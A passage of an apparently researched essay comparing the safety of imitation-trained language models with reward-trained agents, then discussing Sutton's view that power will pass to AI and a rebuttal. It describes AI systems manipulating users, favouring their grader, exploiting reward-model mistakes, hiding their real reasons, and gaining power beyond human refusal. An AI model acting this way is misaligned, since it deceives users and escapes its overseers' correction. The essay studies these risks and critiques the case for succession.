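Because Echo learns from deployment by imitating people, it is good evidence that users' everyday corrections can replace some paid annotation, but it does little to show that AI can do without human data. Imitation limits how far the model can surpass its users. It also gives the model little incentive to manipulate them, because the model is trained to copy the finished code and isn't rewarded for influencing what people write. An agent that maximised user satisfaction would have more room to improve, but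 also more incentive to manipulate users.

### What human text contributes to safety

Byrnes considers today's language models safer in this respect than the agents Silver and Sutton propose. Pretraining makes a model imitate the behavior it reads about, so if people usually answer a request for help politely, the model becomes likely to do so too. A reinforcement learner that watches people doesn't automatically copy them. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue only if that serves its own reward. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in and treat others well, but nobody has given a reinforcement learner such instincts.

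The human prior doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since people also write about lying and cheating, and users can trick a model into ignoring its usual norms. Reward training weakens the prior further. Byrnes saw small but growing signs of ruthless behaviour in early reasoning models, and Apollo Research and OpenAI later found that successive checkpoints of o3 sided more with their grader. In April 2025, Byrnes was reassured by his belief that language models got their abilities overwhelmingly from pretraining. That is less true now, if Ivanov is right that pretraining and everything after it have contributed similar amounts to recent progress. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects the failures to return in full with the next kind of AI, because programmers will write its rewards in code instead of ordinary language. A reward network built from a language model would partly avoid this, though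 the agent could still look for that model's mistakes.

Human text also makes a model's reasoning partly readable. Silver and Sutton think agents can discover more efficient forms of thought through experience, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities that don't correspond to words. If they are right, developers will face a direct trade-off between performance and oversight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's muddled reasoning shows that reward training can quickly make a model's reasoning harder to read, though DeepSeek restored some readability in its next model by giving it readable examples. Even a readable explanation may leave out the real reason for an action, especially if training rewards only the final answer.

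If an agent has a world model, people might also be able to check its plans by asking what it expects each action to cause. That would work only if people understood the concepts the agent had invented. Safety tests may also go out of date, because an agent that learns continually may be different a month later. Sutton raised a related danger with Patel. If an agent sends out copies to learn different things and then merges their knowledge into its own mind, it could take in viruses or hidden goals.

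### Sutton on succession

Sutton is less worried than Byrnes about people losing control, partly because he doesn't think they can keep it forever. He gave Patel four reasons why power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
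4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks the outcome could be good or bad, and encourages people to see it positively. Living things have made copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people are now designing intelligence that can itself design things. He ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life, and says people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that people should be open to change. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that he doesn't expect people to become irrelevant, and he thinks the world will become more interesting for them.

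His political views follow from this. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks the public fears AI partly because it has become so political. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel where he argued that AIs could be free to set their own goals, since people with different goals already live together.

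Patel accepted all four steps but wanted to give AI robust values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

That condition is hard to reconcile with his fourth step. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they may not be able to refuse far more powerful beings. People with different goals cooperate partly because no single person can overpower all the others. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have gained by trading with the people already there but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Succession would be voluntary only if the more powerful side cared about the weaker one or kept accepting its refusals, and nobody yet knows how to build an agent that reliably does either.
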